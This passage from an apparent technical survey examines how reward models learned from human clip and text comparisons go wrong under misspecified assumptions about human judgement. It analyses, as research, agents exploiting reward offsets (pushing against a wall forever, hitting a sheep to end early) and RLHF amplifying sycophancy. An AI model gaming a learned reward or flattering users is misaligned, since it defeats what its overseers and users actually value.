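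Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio to estimate feature weights. Their analysis shows that decision times add the most information when preferences are strong. When preferences were weak, times added little in their simulations but did no harm. They also fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three existing data sets of human choices and used it to simulate further answers. An algorithm then tried to find each simulated person's favourite option within a limited amount of that person's time. In all three data sets, it made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices. But the simulated people followed the model that the algorithm assumed, so the result doesn't show how much information real response times contain.

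Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used data from people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They fitted a model to 100 choices from each person and the time each choice took, then used it to predict 40 of that person's other choices, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. A model fitted to the choices alone predicted less well.

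Response times are harder to use when a task has many parts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only their order. It sorts one annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger differences in value to the faster ones. Because it compares each person only with themselves, a generally slow reader does not distort the ranking. In simulations, it matched the standard model with between 61 and 83 per cent of the data.

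The method performed poorly with real people's response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, with four people answering each question. They suspect that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, fill in categories and write justifications. Agreement among the four people was a better guide to strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

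*ResponseRank* also includes simulated robots and a driving task, but the measure of strength there came from the true difference in reward, not from human judges. Even with that measure, the improvements were often within the margin of error.

Response times for clips also include the time spent watching. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took a few seconds per answer, and much of that may have been viewing time. Even someone with a very strong preference can't respond to an event before seeing it, so a bump at the start of a clip might produce a quick answer and the same bump at the end a slow one. A learner could mistake this for a difference in strength of preference. Measuring from the decisive event would help, but the experimenter would have to know which event that was.

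Attention can also bias errors towards one option. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe Krajbich and colleagues' extension of the diffusion model, in which the drift depends on which option the person is looking at. Suppose two clips are worth 3 and 2.8, and a viewer counts the clip they are looking at in full and the other at half its value. While they look at the first, evidence drifts towards it at 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. While they look at the second, evidence drifts towards that one at 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. A viewer who spends more than about 55 per cent of the time on the second clip will therefore tend to choose it. When clips play side by side, a flashing light or a spectacular crash in one could attract enough attention to decide a close comparison.

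### Two judges and one curve

Fitting one curve to several judges' pooled answers gives wrong results even if the judges agree completely about the rewards. This happens, for example, when one judge has a β of 3, another has a β of 0.3, and each gives half the answers.

| Difference in totals | Careful judge | Noisy judge | Both together | β that fits the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 57% | 76% | 1.17 |
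| 3 | 99.99% | 71% | 86% | 0.59 |

A learner that set β to 1.17 from the closer comparisons would predict 97 per cent correct on the others, but the actual figure is 86. The pooled curve rises quickly and then flattens because the noisy judge still makes mistakes on comparisons that the careful one gets right. Neither judge's own curve has that shape, nor does any logistic curve.

The problem is worse when judges have opposite tastes. If one judge thinks a fast clip is 3 points better than a careful one and the other thinks the reverse, each picks their favourite 95 per cent of the time when β is 1, and their pooled answers split evenly. The learner then scores the clips as equally good and treats the answers as guesses, although both judges are quite sure.

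Differences in how strongly judges prefer one clip add another distortion. Suppose the first judge prefers the fast clip by 4 points and the second prefers the careful one by 1.5. On average, the fast clip is better by 1.25 points. The judges pick it 98 and 18 per cent of the time, which is 58 per cent overall, and the logistic rule turns that into a difference of only 0.33. If a third judge also prefers the careful clip by 1.5, the average still favours the fast clip, by 0.33 points, but its share of the choices falls to 45 per cent. The learner now favours the careful clip, which is wrong if the goal is to maximise average value, but arguably right under majority rule.

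Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* how response times could be used to recover a population's average preference. Their method uses each answer to estimate the difference in value between the options for that judge, giving the choice a large weight if the answer was fast and a weight close to zero if it was slow. A single estimate is very unreliable, but it is right on average whatever the judge's tastes, so the mean of many estimates approaches the population average. The method works even if each judge is anonymous and answers only one question.

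The proof requires all judges to share the same bound a, though the researchers don't need to know its value. In the diffusion model β is 2a, so a shared bound means a shared β. The method can therefore handle the judges with opposite tastes but not the careful and noisy judges in the table above. In this model, a nearly indifferent person takes a² units of time on average, so one with half the usual bound answers four times as fast. The method would wrongly treat these fast answers as signs of strong preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal bounds in an appendix. ResponseRank avoids the problem by comparing times only within one annotator's answers, which requires a record of who gave each answer.

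In simulations of mixed populations, the pooled logistic fit stopped short of the true average however many answers it had, while the new method kept getting closer. The researchers also used real answers from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately and used the average as the target. With 5,000 anonymous answers, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without, or errors of roughly 4 degrees and 6 to 7 degrees. Response times improved the estimate modestly, in a task with only two features and no clips to watch.

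### Errors that repeat

Random errors in judging the difference between two clips favour each clip about equally often, so collecting more answers reduces their effect. A bias favours the same kind of clip each time. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* reports simulations in which symmetric noise in perception caused no systematic reversals of preference. A bias against options that end badly can cause such reversals, even when people's own evidence favours the option they reject. If the cold-water students' preference for the longer trial is an error, it is a systematic one.

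Asking the same question twice helps to tell the two apart, provided people don't remember their first answer. A judge with a strong bias nearly always repeats the same answer, so high consistency doesn't prove accuracy. When the difference and β are both 1, a judge gives the same answer both times about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who has no preference and guesses. An experimenter would need about 170 repeated questions to detect this gap reliably.

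Random guessing does limited harm, because it only pulls the pooled answers towards an even split. Guessing becomes a bias when people choose by something irrelevant, such as which clip is on the left. Experimenters can turn this bias into random error by shuffling the sides. They can't do the same when people with no preference pick the clip with more movement, because the movement is part of the clip whichever side it's on.

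Participants in the study by Drugowitsch and colleagues leaned slightly towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, although the decks came up in random order. So errors on successive questions may not be independent, even when people try to judge each question on its merits.

### Choice blindness

Some researchers doubt that annotators have stable preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick that psychologists had earlier used on choices between photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies by an AI system. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them a reply labelled as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected.

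People failed to point out the swap in 91 per cent of the 200 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86 to 94. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four. Their explanations fell into several groups:

| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Details from the reply the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
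| Details from the swapped reply | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

The clearest failures, in which people praised features of a reply they had rejected moments earlier, were only about a fifth of the cases. More than a third of the explanations still matched the original choice, which suggests that many people remembered what they had liked but did not notice, or did not mention, that the page showed something else. The page displayed one reply without its original label, and people who trust a website may assume that they are the ones who are confused. Wu replies that if people notice the switch but don't say so, it makes no difference to a company that collects only the labels.

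However, a normal system records the label before any explanation and doesn't swap it. The experiment shows that people are bad at monitoring their choices after making them. They might still have chosen for good reasons, and might choose the same way again. Wu lists repeated testing of the same preferences as future work, which would be more direct evidence. Participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, but this could reflect differences in taste as well as unstable preferences.

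The study used short texts about unfamiliar topics, so it doesn't show whether a swap of two robot clips would be easier or harder to notice. It might be easier if one robot had fallen over, or harder if both were wandering around the same room.

### Answers without a preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because they were asked. A "constructed preference" is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. It contains some information about the person's values but can change with the context. Other answers come from a misread question or a confusing form, and some express a settled view.

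In the PRISM data set, people rated AI replies from 1 to 100. One annotator saw "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57 per cent of these as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences.

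Those percentages describe only the inconsistent cases. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, 136 (about 20 per cent) had ratings that differed by 15 points or more. The rest were reasonably consistent. The classification also depends on judging whether the material gave people any basis for a preference, since a non-attitude and a careless answer can produce the same ratings.

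A second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

These errors seem to lean towards rating material as less harmful. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. If the errors were symmetric noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had about the same average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, though, because someone who scores every harmful request near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone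 who uses the middle of the scale.

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that a more elaborate noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and question, could account for all this. They accept that such models exist but reply that an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative in a particular context. A person who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. They worry about a model that can't distinguish this person from someone whose answer depends on the wording or order of the options.

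Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention alone does not explain why annotators were inconsistent, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across data sets, or whether removing inconsistent answers would produce better reward models. Because checking every answer would be expensive, they suggest repeating a small subset of questions.

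They also accept that many straightforward comparisons probably reflect stable preferences. This matters for clips because most robot tasks come with an instruction about what counts as better. A viewer who knows that the robot should reach the door doesn't need to consult their own values to compare two clips. The ratings in both data sets, by contrast, concern text, often on moral or political questions, where people have more reason to be undecided.

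Clips can still give a viewer no basis for choosing. Early in training, both robots may be twitching on the floor, and a viewer who must pick one may pick whichever twitches more. Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. A "can't tell" button, like the one in the delivery study, keeps some guesses out of the data, but only when people realise they are guessing.

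## What reward is learned when the assumptions fail

Judges may go by the peak and the end of a clip, think about where the robot is heading, or guess. A learner that assumes they add up steps looks for the step rewards that best explain their answers. It nearly always finds some, even when the assumption is wrong, so finding them doesn't reveal the error. Statisticians call a mismatch between the assumed model and the process behind the data misspecification. How much harm it does depends on how the judges depart from the model and on which clips they were shown.

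### The closest sum to the answers

Most learners use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens when no rewards fit the answers exactly. For each pair of clips, let p be the true probability that a judge picks clip A and q the probability that the model predicts. The average loss is then

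loss = constant + Σ f(A, B) · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Here f(A, B) is the share of comparisons that are between A and B. The bracketed expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ more. The constant comes from the randomness of the answers, which no choice of rewards can reduce. The learner therefore finds the sum of rewards whose predictions come closest to the judges' choices, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

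Suppose a good step is worth 4 and a poor step 1, and a judge scores a clip by averaging its best moment and its last. The judge compares (4, 4, 1) with (1, 1, 4). The first scores 2.5 and the second scores 4, so with β = 1 the judge picks the second with probability 0.82. An additive learner ignores the order of the steps, so it can only attribute this preference to the second clip having one more poor step and one fewer good step. To reproduce the 0.82, it has to score good steps 1.5 below poor steps. More answers about the same pair would only make that estimate more precise, and an agent trained on the result would seek out poor steps.

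Comparing other pairs can correct the mistake. When the same judge compares (4, 4, 4) with (1, 1, 1), the judge scores them 4 and 1 and picks the first 95 per cent of the time. The table shows what the learner infers from different mixtures of the two comparisons.

| Share of comparisons that are (4, 4, 1) against (1, 1, 4) | Learned value of a good step minus a poor one |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.50 |
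| 90% | −0.35 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

The sign is wrong only if the misleading pair makes up more than about 81 per cent of the data. With an even mixture, the learner ranks the steps correctly but predicts the answers to both questions poorly. It predicts that (4, 4, 1) wins 62 per cent of the time, when it actually wins 18 per cent, and that (4, 4, 4) wins 81 per cent of the time, when it actually wins 95 per cent.

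If the judge sees every pair of the eight possible three-step clips equally often, the learned difference is 0.71. A judge who averaged all three steps would produce a difference of 1, so the learned difference has the right sign but is too small.

Two other ways of balancing the questions have odder results. The first reverses both clips in the misleading pair to make a second question, (1, 4, 4) against (4, 1, 1), in which the clip with more good steps wins 82 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of both questions, the answers cancel exactly and the learned difference is zero, so the learner can't tell good steps from poor ones. The second uses only pairs that end with the same kind of step, which removes every answer that favours the clip with fewer good steps. But this judge is indifferent between the clips in most of these pairs, and the learned difference is only 0.32.

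*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) notes that when a logistic model is misspecified, its fitted scores still exist and are unique up to an added constant, provided no option's chance of winning a comparison gets too close to zero. These scores may not recover the underlying preferences, so a stable, unique answer doesn't show that the model is right. Checking the fitted model's predictions pair by pair is more informative, and would have exposed the problem in the even mixture above.

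### What even perfect answers leave open

The learned reward can lead to the wrong policy even when people follow the assumed model exactly and answer every possible question infinitely often. A preference model is identifiable if the rewards that best fit such data always lead to the same best policies as the true rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The clips with zero regret are exactly those in which every action is the best available, so the learner can find the best actions in each state from the top-ranked clips. Knox and colleagues also prove that the partial return model can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

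The simplest failure occurs when judges never make errors. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares finished clips prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. A learner could therefore fit the judge's answers perfectly by giving the win a reward of 9, and so train the agent to play safe when it should gamble.

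The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose a robot can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10 or take a longer route of two steps. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4 and worse if each has a reward of −6. In both cases, an error-free judge comparing single steps prefers a step of the longer route to the one-step exit, so these comparisons don't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for clips of any fixed length.

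A second failure affects tasks that can end early. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, even when judges make errors. But in a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. The constant does no harm if all runs have the same length, because it adds the same total to each. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason many researchers force tasks to have a fixed length.

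One proposed remedy is to include clips that end early and assign zero reward to the remaining steps. This fixes the zero point of the reward scale, but it assumes that people attach no value to the time after the task ends. They might value that time if, for example, a van that finishes its delivery early can start another one.

The third failure concerns the discount factor. The partial return of a one-step clip is that step's reward whatever the discount factor is, so one-step comparisons can't show which factor the judge has in mind, and someone has to supply it. The choice matters because a reward of 3 now is better than a reward of 5 two steps later if the factor is 0.5, but worse if it is 0.9. The regret of a single step does depend on the discount factor, because regret takes future rewards into account.

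### Why errors carry information about size

Judges' errors can show whether a gamble between winning 11 and losing 10 is worth taking. Under the logistic rule with β = 0.1, people prefer winning to playing safe 75 per cent of the time and playing safe to losing 73 per cent of the time. The learned reward therefore places the win further from zero than the loss, so the gamble is worth taking. With a win of 9, the first figure would be 71 per cent and the gamble would not be worth taking. The decision depends on a difference of about two percentage points in how often people make mistakes, and it would take roughly 4,000 answers to each question to distinguish that difference from chance.

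The inferred reward also depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. Suppose losses are more vivid on screen, so that people pick the safe clip over the losing one 78 per cent of the time without thinking any worse of the loss. The learner would infer a loss of 12.7, which would lead the agent to play safe, even though people's ranking of the outcomes and opinion of the gamble had not changed. Any of the influences on error rates described earlier, such as similar clips, long clips or a careless judge, can distort trade-offs in this way.

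Large differences in value cause the opposite problem. With β = 1, people would wrongly prefer playing safe to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. No realistic data set could distinguish these two rates. Knox and colleagues simulated risky tasks with stakes of this kind, using 3,000 comparisons per task and ten tasks for each combination of stakes. For two of the four combinations, learning from error-free partial return answers failed on every task. When logistic errors were added to the answers, it solved the tasks in one of these combinations but still none in the other. A learner that used regret performed near-optimally on all the tasks, with or without errors.

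A result about learning from people's actions, rather than their comparisons, leads to the same conclusion. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees someone choose actions while still learning which ones are good. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per step approaches zero over time, copying the person's latest action is enough to find good actions, but no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. If the observer instead assumes that the person's errors follow the logistic rule, this assumption provides the extra information needed to work out the sizes from the frequencies of the actions, once a zero point is fixed.

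### Policies learned from simulated and human answers

The theorems assume unlimited data, so Knox and colleagues also measured how well agents did after learning from limited data. They generated 100 random versions of the delivery map and used each preference model to produce preferences between three-move clips. They then learned a reward from each dataset using the same model that had produced it. The table shows the number of maps on which the resulting policy came close to the best possible one.

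| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

In this test neither learner was misspecified, so the gap shows how informative each kind of answer is, not which kind people give. The researchers then generated answers with one model and learned from them with the other. Both mismatched combinations did worse than the matched ones, but a partial return learner did better with regret-based answers than a regret learner did with answers based on partial return. This favours partial return, the simpler model, when nobody knows how people judge. Knox and colleagues don't see the result as a problem for the regret model, because they think people don't judge by partial return.

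The results are less clear-cut for the human answers from the delivery study. With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both learners always produced near-optimal driving, even though the additive model predicted the same people's answers less well. The regret learner usually earned slightly more at these sizes. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the additive learner.

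This success, despite a modest mismatch with human judgement, depended on including pairs in which a clip ended early. When Knox and colleagues left those pairs out, the partial return learner scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. The regret learner scored 0.999. Without those pairs, the data did not determine the zero point of the partial return learner's reward scale.

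### When regret is mistaken for reward

Knox and colleagues (2023) explain why an additive learner can do well with people who judge by regret. The learner recovers each action's optimal advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. It then treats the optimal advantage as a reward and trains an agent to maximise the sum of these rewards.

If the learner has recovered the advantage exactly, the mistake doesn't change which policies are best. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. A run's total is therefore at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent takes a best action at every step. The discount factor no longer matters either, because the best possible future is worth 0 from every state.

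An advantage mistaken for a reward can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, an agent must explore a good deal before it can tell a step towards the goal from a step away. The advantages of those steps are 0 and −2, so an agent trained on them can tell the difference immediately. In simulations on 100 maps, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

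Comparisons of equal-length clips can't rule out that the learned values are all off by the same constant, and this error can give the agent a reason not to finish. In the same grid, bumping into the outer wall wastes one step and has an advantage of −1. If the learner adds 1.5 to every value, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a bump into the wall scores 0.5. The agent can then collect 0.5 per step for ever by pushing against the wall, so it never needs to finish. A constant of 0.5 would be harmless here, because the bump would still score −0.5.

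A large negative constant has the reverse effect. Suppose hitting a sheep has an advantage of −90 and the learner subtracts 30 from every step. Driving five steps to the destination totals −150, while hitting a sheep next to the van totals −120, so the van hits the sheep to end the run sooner.

Knox and colleagues summarise these cases by the best loop, the highest-scoring way to leave a state and come back to it. If the loop's total is positive, the agent tends to keep going, and if it is negative, the agent tends to stop. They compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest learned value in each state, whose choices don't change when a constant is added to every value. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of those.

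An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value avoids the problem, but if people were judging by partial return, the learned values would be ordinary rewards and the agent would maximise only immediate reward. Including clips that end early is safer when we don't know how people judge. It moves the highest value in each state towards zero, though not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

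An advantage is also specific to one environment. If a new sofa blocks the robot's usual path, rolling forward no longer moves it. A learned reward that depends only on the position and the action still gives that action a 0, while the first step of a detour still scores −2. The robot would therefore push against the sofa instead of going around it. Under the true reward, which is −1 for every step, it would have taken the detour.

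Comparing whole runs that begin in the same state makes regret and partial return agree, apart from the effects of luck. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole runs partly to reduce misspecification. Its simulated judges follow the logistic rule, so the experiments don't test whether people judge whole runs more additively than short clips. People also have more chance to forget parts of a longer clip.

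None of this helps an additive learner with a peak-end judge, whose answers no set of step values can reproduce.

### How small errors in the model can become large errors in the reward

The peak-end judge in the opening example differs so much from the model that a badly wrong reward is hardly surprising. If that judge had averaged all three steps, (4, 4, 1) would have won 73 per cent of the time instead of 18. More troublingly, a model could predict people almost perfectly and still lead to the wrong reward.

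Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study learning from demonstrations, not comparisons. They show that when actions vary continuously, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions only in tiny regions around the actions that the learner recorded, so the overall difference is small but the evidence is completely misleading. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

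They also give a condition under which the damage is limited:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The number c measures how sharply the probability of each action changes with the reward. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person never turns away from something because it became more rewarding. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

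The bound doesn't carry over directly to comparisons of equal-length clips, because there is no positive c until at least the zero of the scale is fixed. A peak-end judge creates further flat stretches, because changing a step that is neither the peak nor the end doesn't affect the judge's answer.

In experiments with simulated biases, such as undervaluing the future, the error in the learned reward grew steadily with the error in the model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. The players allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the model more like the real players, its estimate of the goal improved. These results are encouraging, but the unknown reward in these tasks was a single number, such as the position of the pad. When a reward has dozens of features,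 an error in one weight can offset an error in another, which makes both harder to detect.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that assume logistic errors around the best action. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes logistic errors infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

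Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a gloomier conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. A tiny reward and its exact opposite are numerically close, yet they rank every policy in reverse order. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They then ask what a learner could conclude in the worst case, across all possible rewards. The results for the usual models of demonstrations are:

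| What the learner gets slightly wrong | Worst-case error in the reward |
|---|---|
| The person's rationality parameter | None |
| The person's discount factor | Very large, however small the mistake |
| How actions lead to new states | Very large, however small the mistake |
| The person's action probabilities | Very large, however small the mistake |

Getting the rationality parameter wrong is harmless because changing it only scales all the rewards by the same factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) began this line of work by examining exactly which mismatches each behavioural model is robust to. The result for the rationality parameter assumes that one value applies throughout, so it does not cover judgements pooled from careful and careless judges.

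The result about discounting depends on reward terms that don't affect behaviour. Suppose every step from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. With discount factor γ, these terms cancel over a run, so no demonstration can rule them out. If the learner assumes a γ of 0.91 and the true value is 0.90, they no longer fully cancel, and each step has 0.01 · Φ(s′) left over. This is negligible if Φ is about 1, but if Φ reaches 1,000, it is 10 per step and can outweigh the real reward.

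The main disagreement is over whether anyone should worry about a Φ of 1,000. A theorem about all possible rewards must cover that case, but a reward built from three sensible features may be unable to represent it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. Comparisons of clips are also less exposed to this ambiguity, because under the partial return model the extra terms would add to a clip's total the difference in Φ between its end and its start, which would change people's answers.

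The theorem about action probabilities may also be less serious in practice than it sounds. People with a weak preference behave much like people with the opposite weak preference, so a small error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. In comparisons, a bias of two percentage points can turn a 51 per cent preference into a 49 per cent one, but it can't reverse a 90 per cent preference, at least when the learner can fit each pair separately.

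*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a reward learned from comparisons when the learner can't observe the full state and has to estimate it. One part of the error comes from having too few answers, and another comes from errors in the state estimates. The paper assumes that answers follow the logistic rule, so the bound doesn't cover people who judge a trajectory by its peak and end. But it still usefully illustrates misspecification in general, because collecting more answers reduces only the first part of the error.

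How accurate a learned reward must be also depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can tolerate a false account of the expert's goals, as long as it helps the imitation, but someone who wants to know what a person values can't. A reward that makes a van drive well on the map where people judged it is good enough for imitation. A reward meant for new maps, or for a much more capable agent, has to come closer to describing what people value.

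### Language models and the single score

When companies train a language model on human comparisons, the reward model usually gives one score to a whole response. This treats the response as a clip with a single step, so the assumption that people add up steps doesn't apply within it. If a reader judges an essay mainly by its best paragraph and its conclusion, the reward model can in principle learn to score it the same way, because its input is the complete text. The reversed reward for (4, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4) therefore can't arise.

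Language models produce text one piece at a time, but in the usual method, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the model receives a reward of zero until the last piece and then receives the score for the whole response. This method doesn't use human judgements of individual pieces.

In a conversation with several turns, each response is a step. Knox and colleagues observe that the developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Sparrow learned a score for each response, then trained the model to maximise only the score of its next response. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, which the developers did not justify. If the scores are ordinary rewards, the method ignores how a response affects later turns. A model might then never ask a clarifying question, because the question has little value until the user answers it.

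Knox and colleagues offer a more favourable reading. If people already consider where a conversation is heading when they compare responses, the score is an advantage rather than a reward. Choosing the response with the highest score is then the right policy, and the developers' algorithm needs no change. This would explain why the method works so well. However, the delivery study doesn't show whether people who rate chatbot responses look ahead in the same way. Anyone who wants to add up the scores over a conversation would need to find out whether they do, because summing advantages and summing rewards require different learning methods.

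The assumptions about noise apply fully to language models. The sizes of the scores still depend on error rates, the answers still come from people who differ, and the fit still depends on which pairs those people compared. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a small example with four possible responses, two of which share a trait, such as agreeing with the user. Judges favour the trait, as measured by the average log-odds of choosing a response with it over one without it. But no set of logistic scores can reproduce all their choices, and the best-fitting scores are lower on average for the responses with the trait. The error could just as easily go the other way, so that training encourages a trait that judges dislike on the whole.

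Some methods add a second source of misspecification, the limits of the model being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly until its probabilities explain the comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers judges who follow the logistic rule perfectly. Even with such judges, the language model may be unable to express the true reward. DPO then learns the closest reward the model can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result can reverse a preference, or leave the model with a lower average reward than it had before training.

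A good fit can be equally uninformative about people. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the logistic model fits automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred responses come from one source and the rejected responses come independently from another. Each response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write all the preferred responses and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The scores will predict the labels well, but they indicate which model probably wrote a response.

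Developers also use language models as judges, and these may not make the same kinds of errors as people. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) suggests that when a language model labels the comparisons, a learner could treat the answers as free of noise instead of assuming logistic errors. The learner would then avoid drawing conclusions from meaningless error rates, but the answers would give it only a ranking, which isn't enough to decide whether a win of 11 is worth the risk of losing 10.

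## Reward models and questioning methods that address the mismatch

Researchers who doubt that people add up steps can use a reward model that allows for the effects of memory, emphasis or bias on people's judgements. They can also change the clips, display or instructions so that people's answers come closer to what an additive model predicts. Either approach may produce a better agent, but neither guarantees that the learned reward describes what people value.

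### A reward with memory and emphasis

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) object to the standard model's assumptions that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. Their model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process a clip and produce two numbers for each step.

The number r(t) is the reward of step t. It can depend on everything in the clip up to that point, so a second bump can cost more than a first without anyone having to add a tally to the state. The number w(t) is the step's importance weight, which depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. For a clip of H steps, the score is

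score = w(1)·r(1) + w(2)·r(2) + … + w(H)·r(H)

The difference between two clips' scores then goes into the usual logistic rule, and the network learns the rewards and weights together by minimising the cross-entropy loss.

For each step, the network divides attention among all the steps of the clip, in shares that add up to 1. A step's weight is the average share it receives. If the middle step of a three-step clip is a bump and receives shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its weight is 0.6 and the weights of the other two steps add up to 0.4. Because the weights always add up to 1, the score is a weighted average. When the weights are all equal, the score ranks clips of the same length exactly as a sum would.

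This model can describe the judge who averages a clip's best moment and its last. Suppose again that a good step is worth 4 and a poor one 1. The clip (4, 4, 1) scores 2.5 with weights of ½, 0 and ½, and the clip (1, 1, 4) scores 4 with all the weight on the last step. The model can therefore predict that this judge prefers the second clip without assigning poor steps a higher value than good ones.

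However, the agent trains on the rewards without the weights. An agent comparing these two clips would get totals of 9 and 6 and choose the first, which the judge rejects 82 per cent of the time. The comparisons don't show whether the judge's emphasis on the peak and the end is a quirk of memory or a real preference for runs that finish well. Leaving out the weights corrects a quirk of memory, but it would also keep the agent from learning a real preference.

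The extra flexibility that improves the fit also makes the reward harder to identify, because other combinations of rewards and weights fit the same answers. The last step's reward can depend on the whole clip, so the network could set that reward to the verdict on the whole clip, 2.5 for one clip and 4 for the other, and give the last step all the weight. The judge's answers would then not constrain the earlier steps' rewards, but the agent would still train on them.

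### Results with the researchers' own labels

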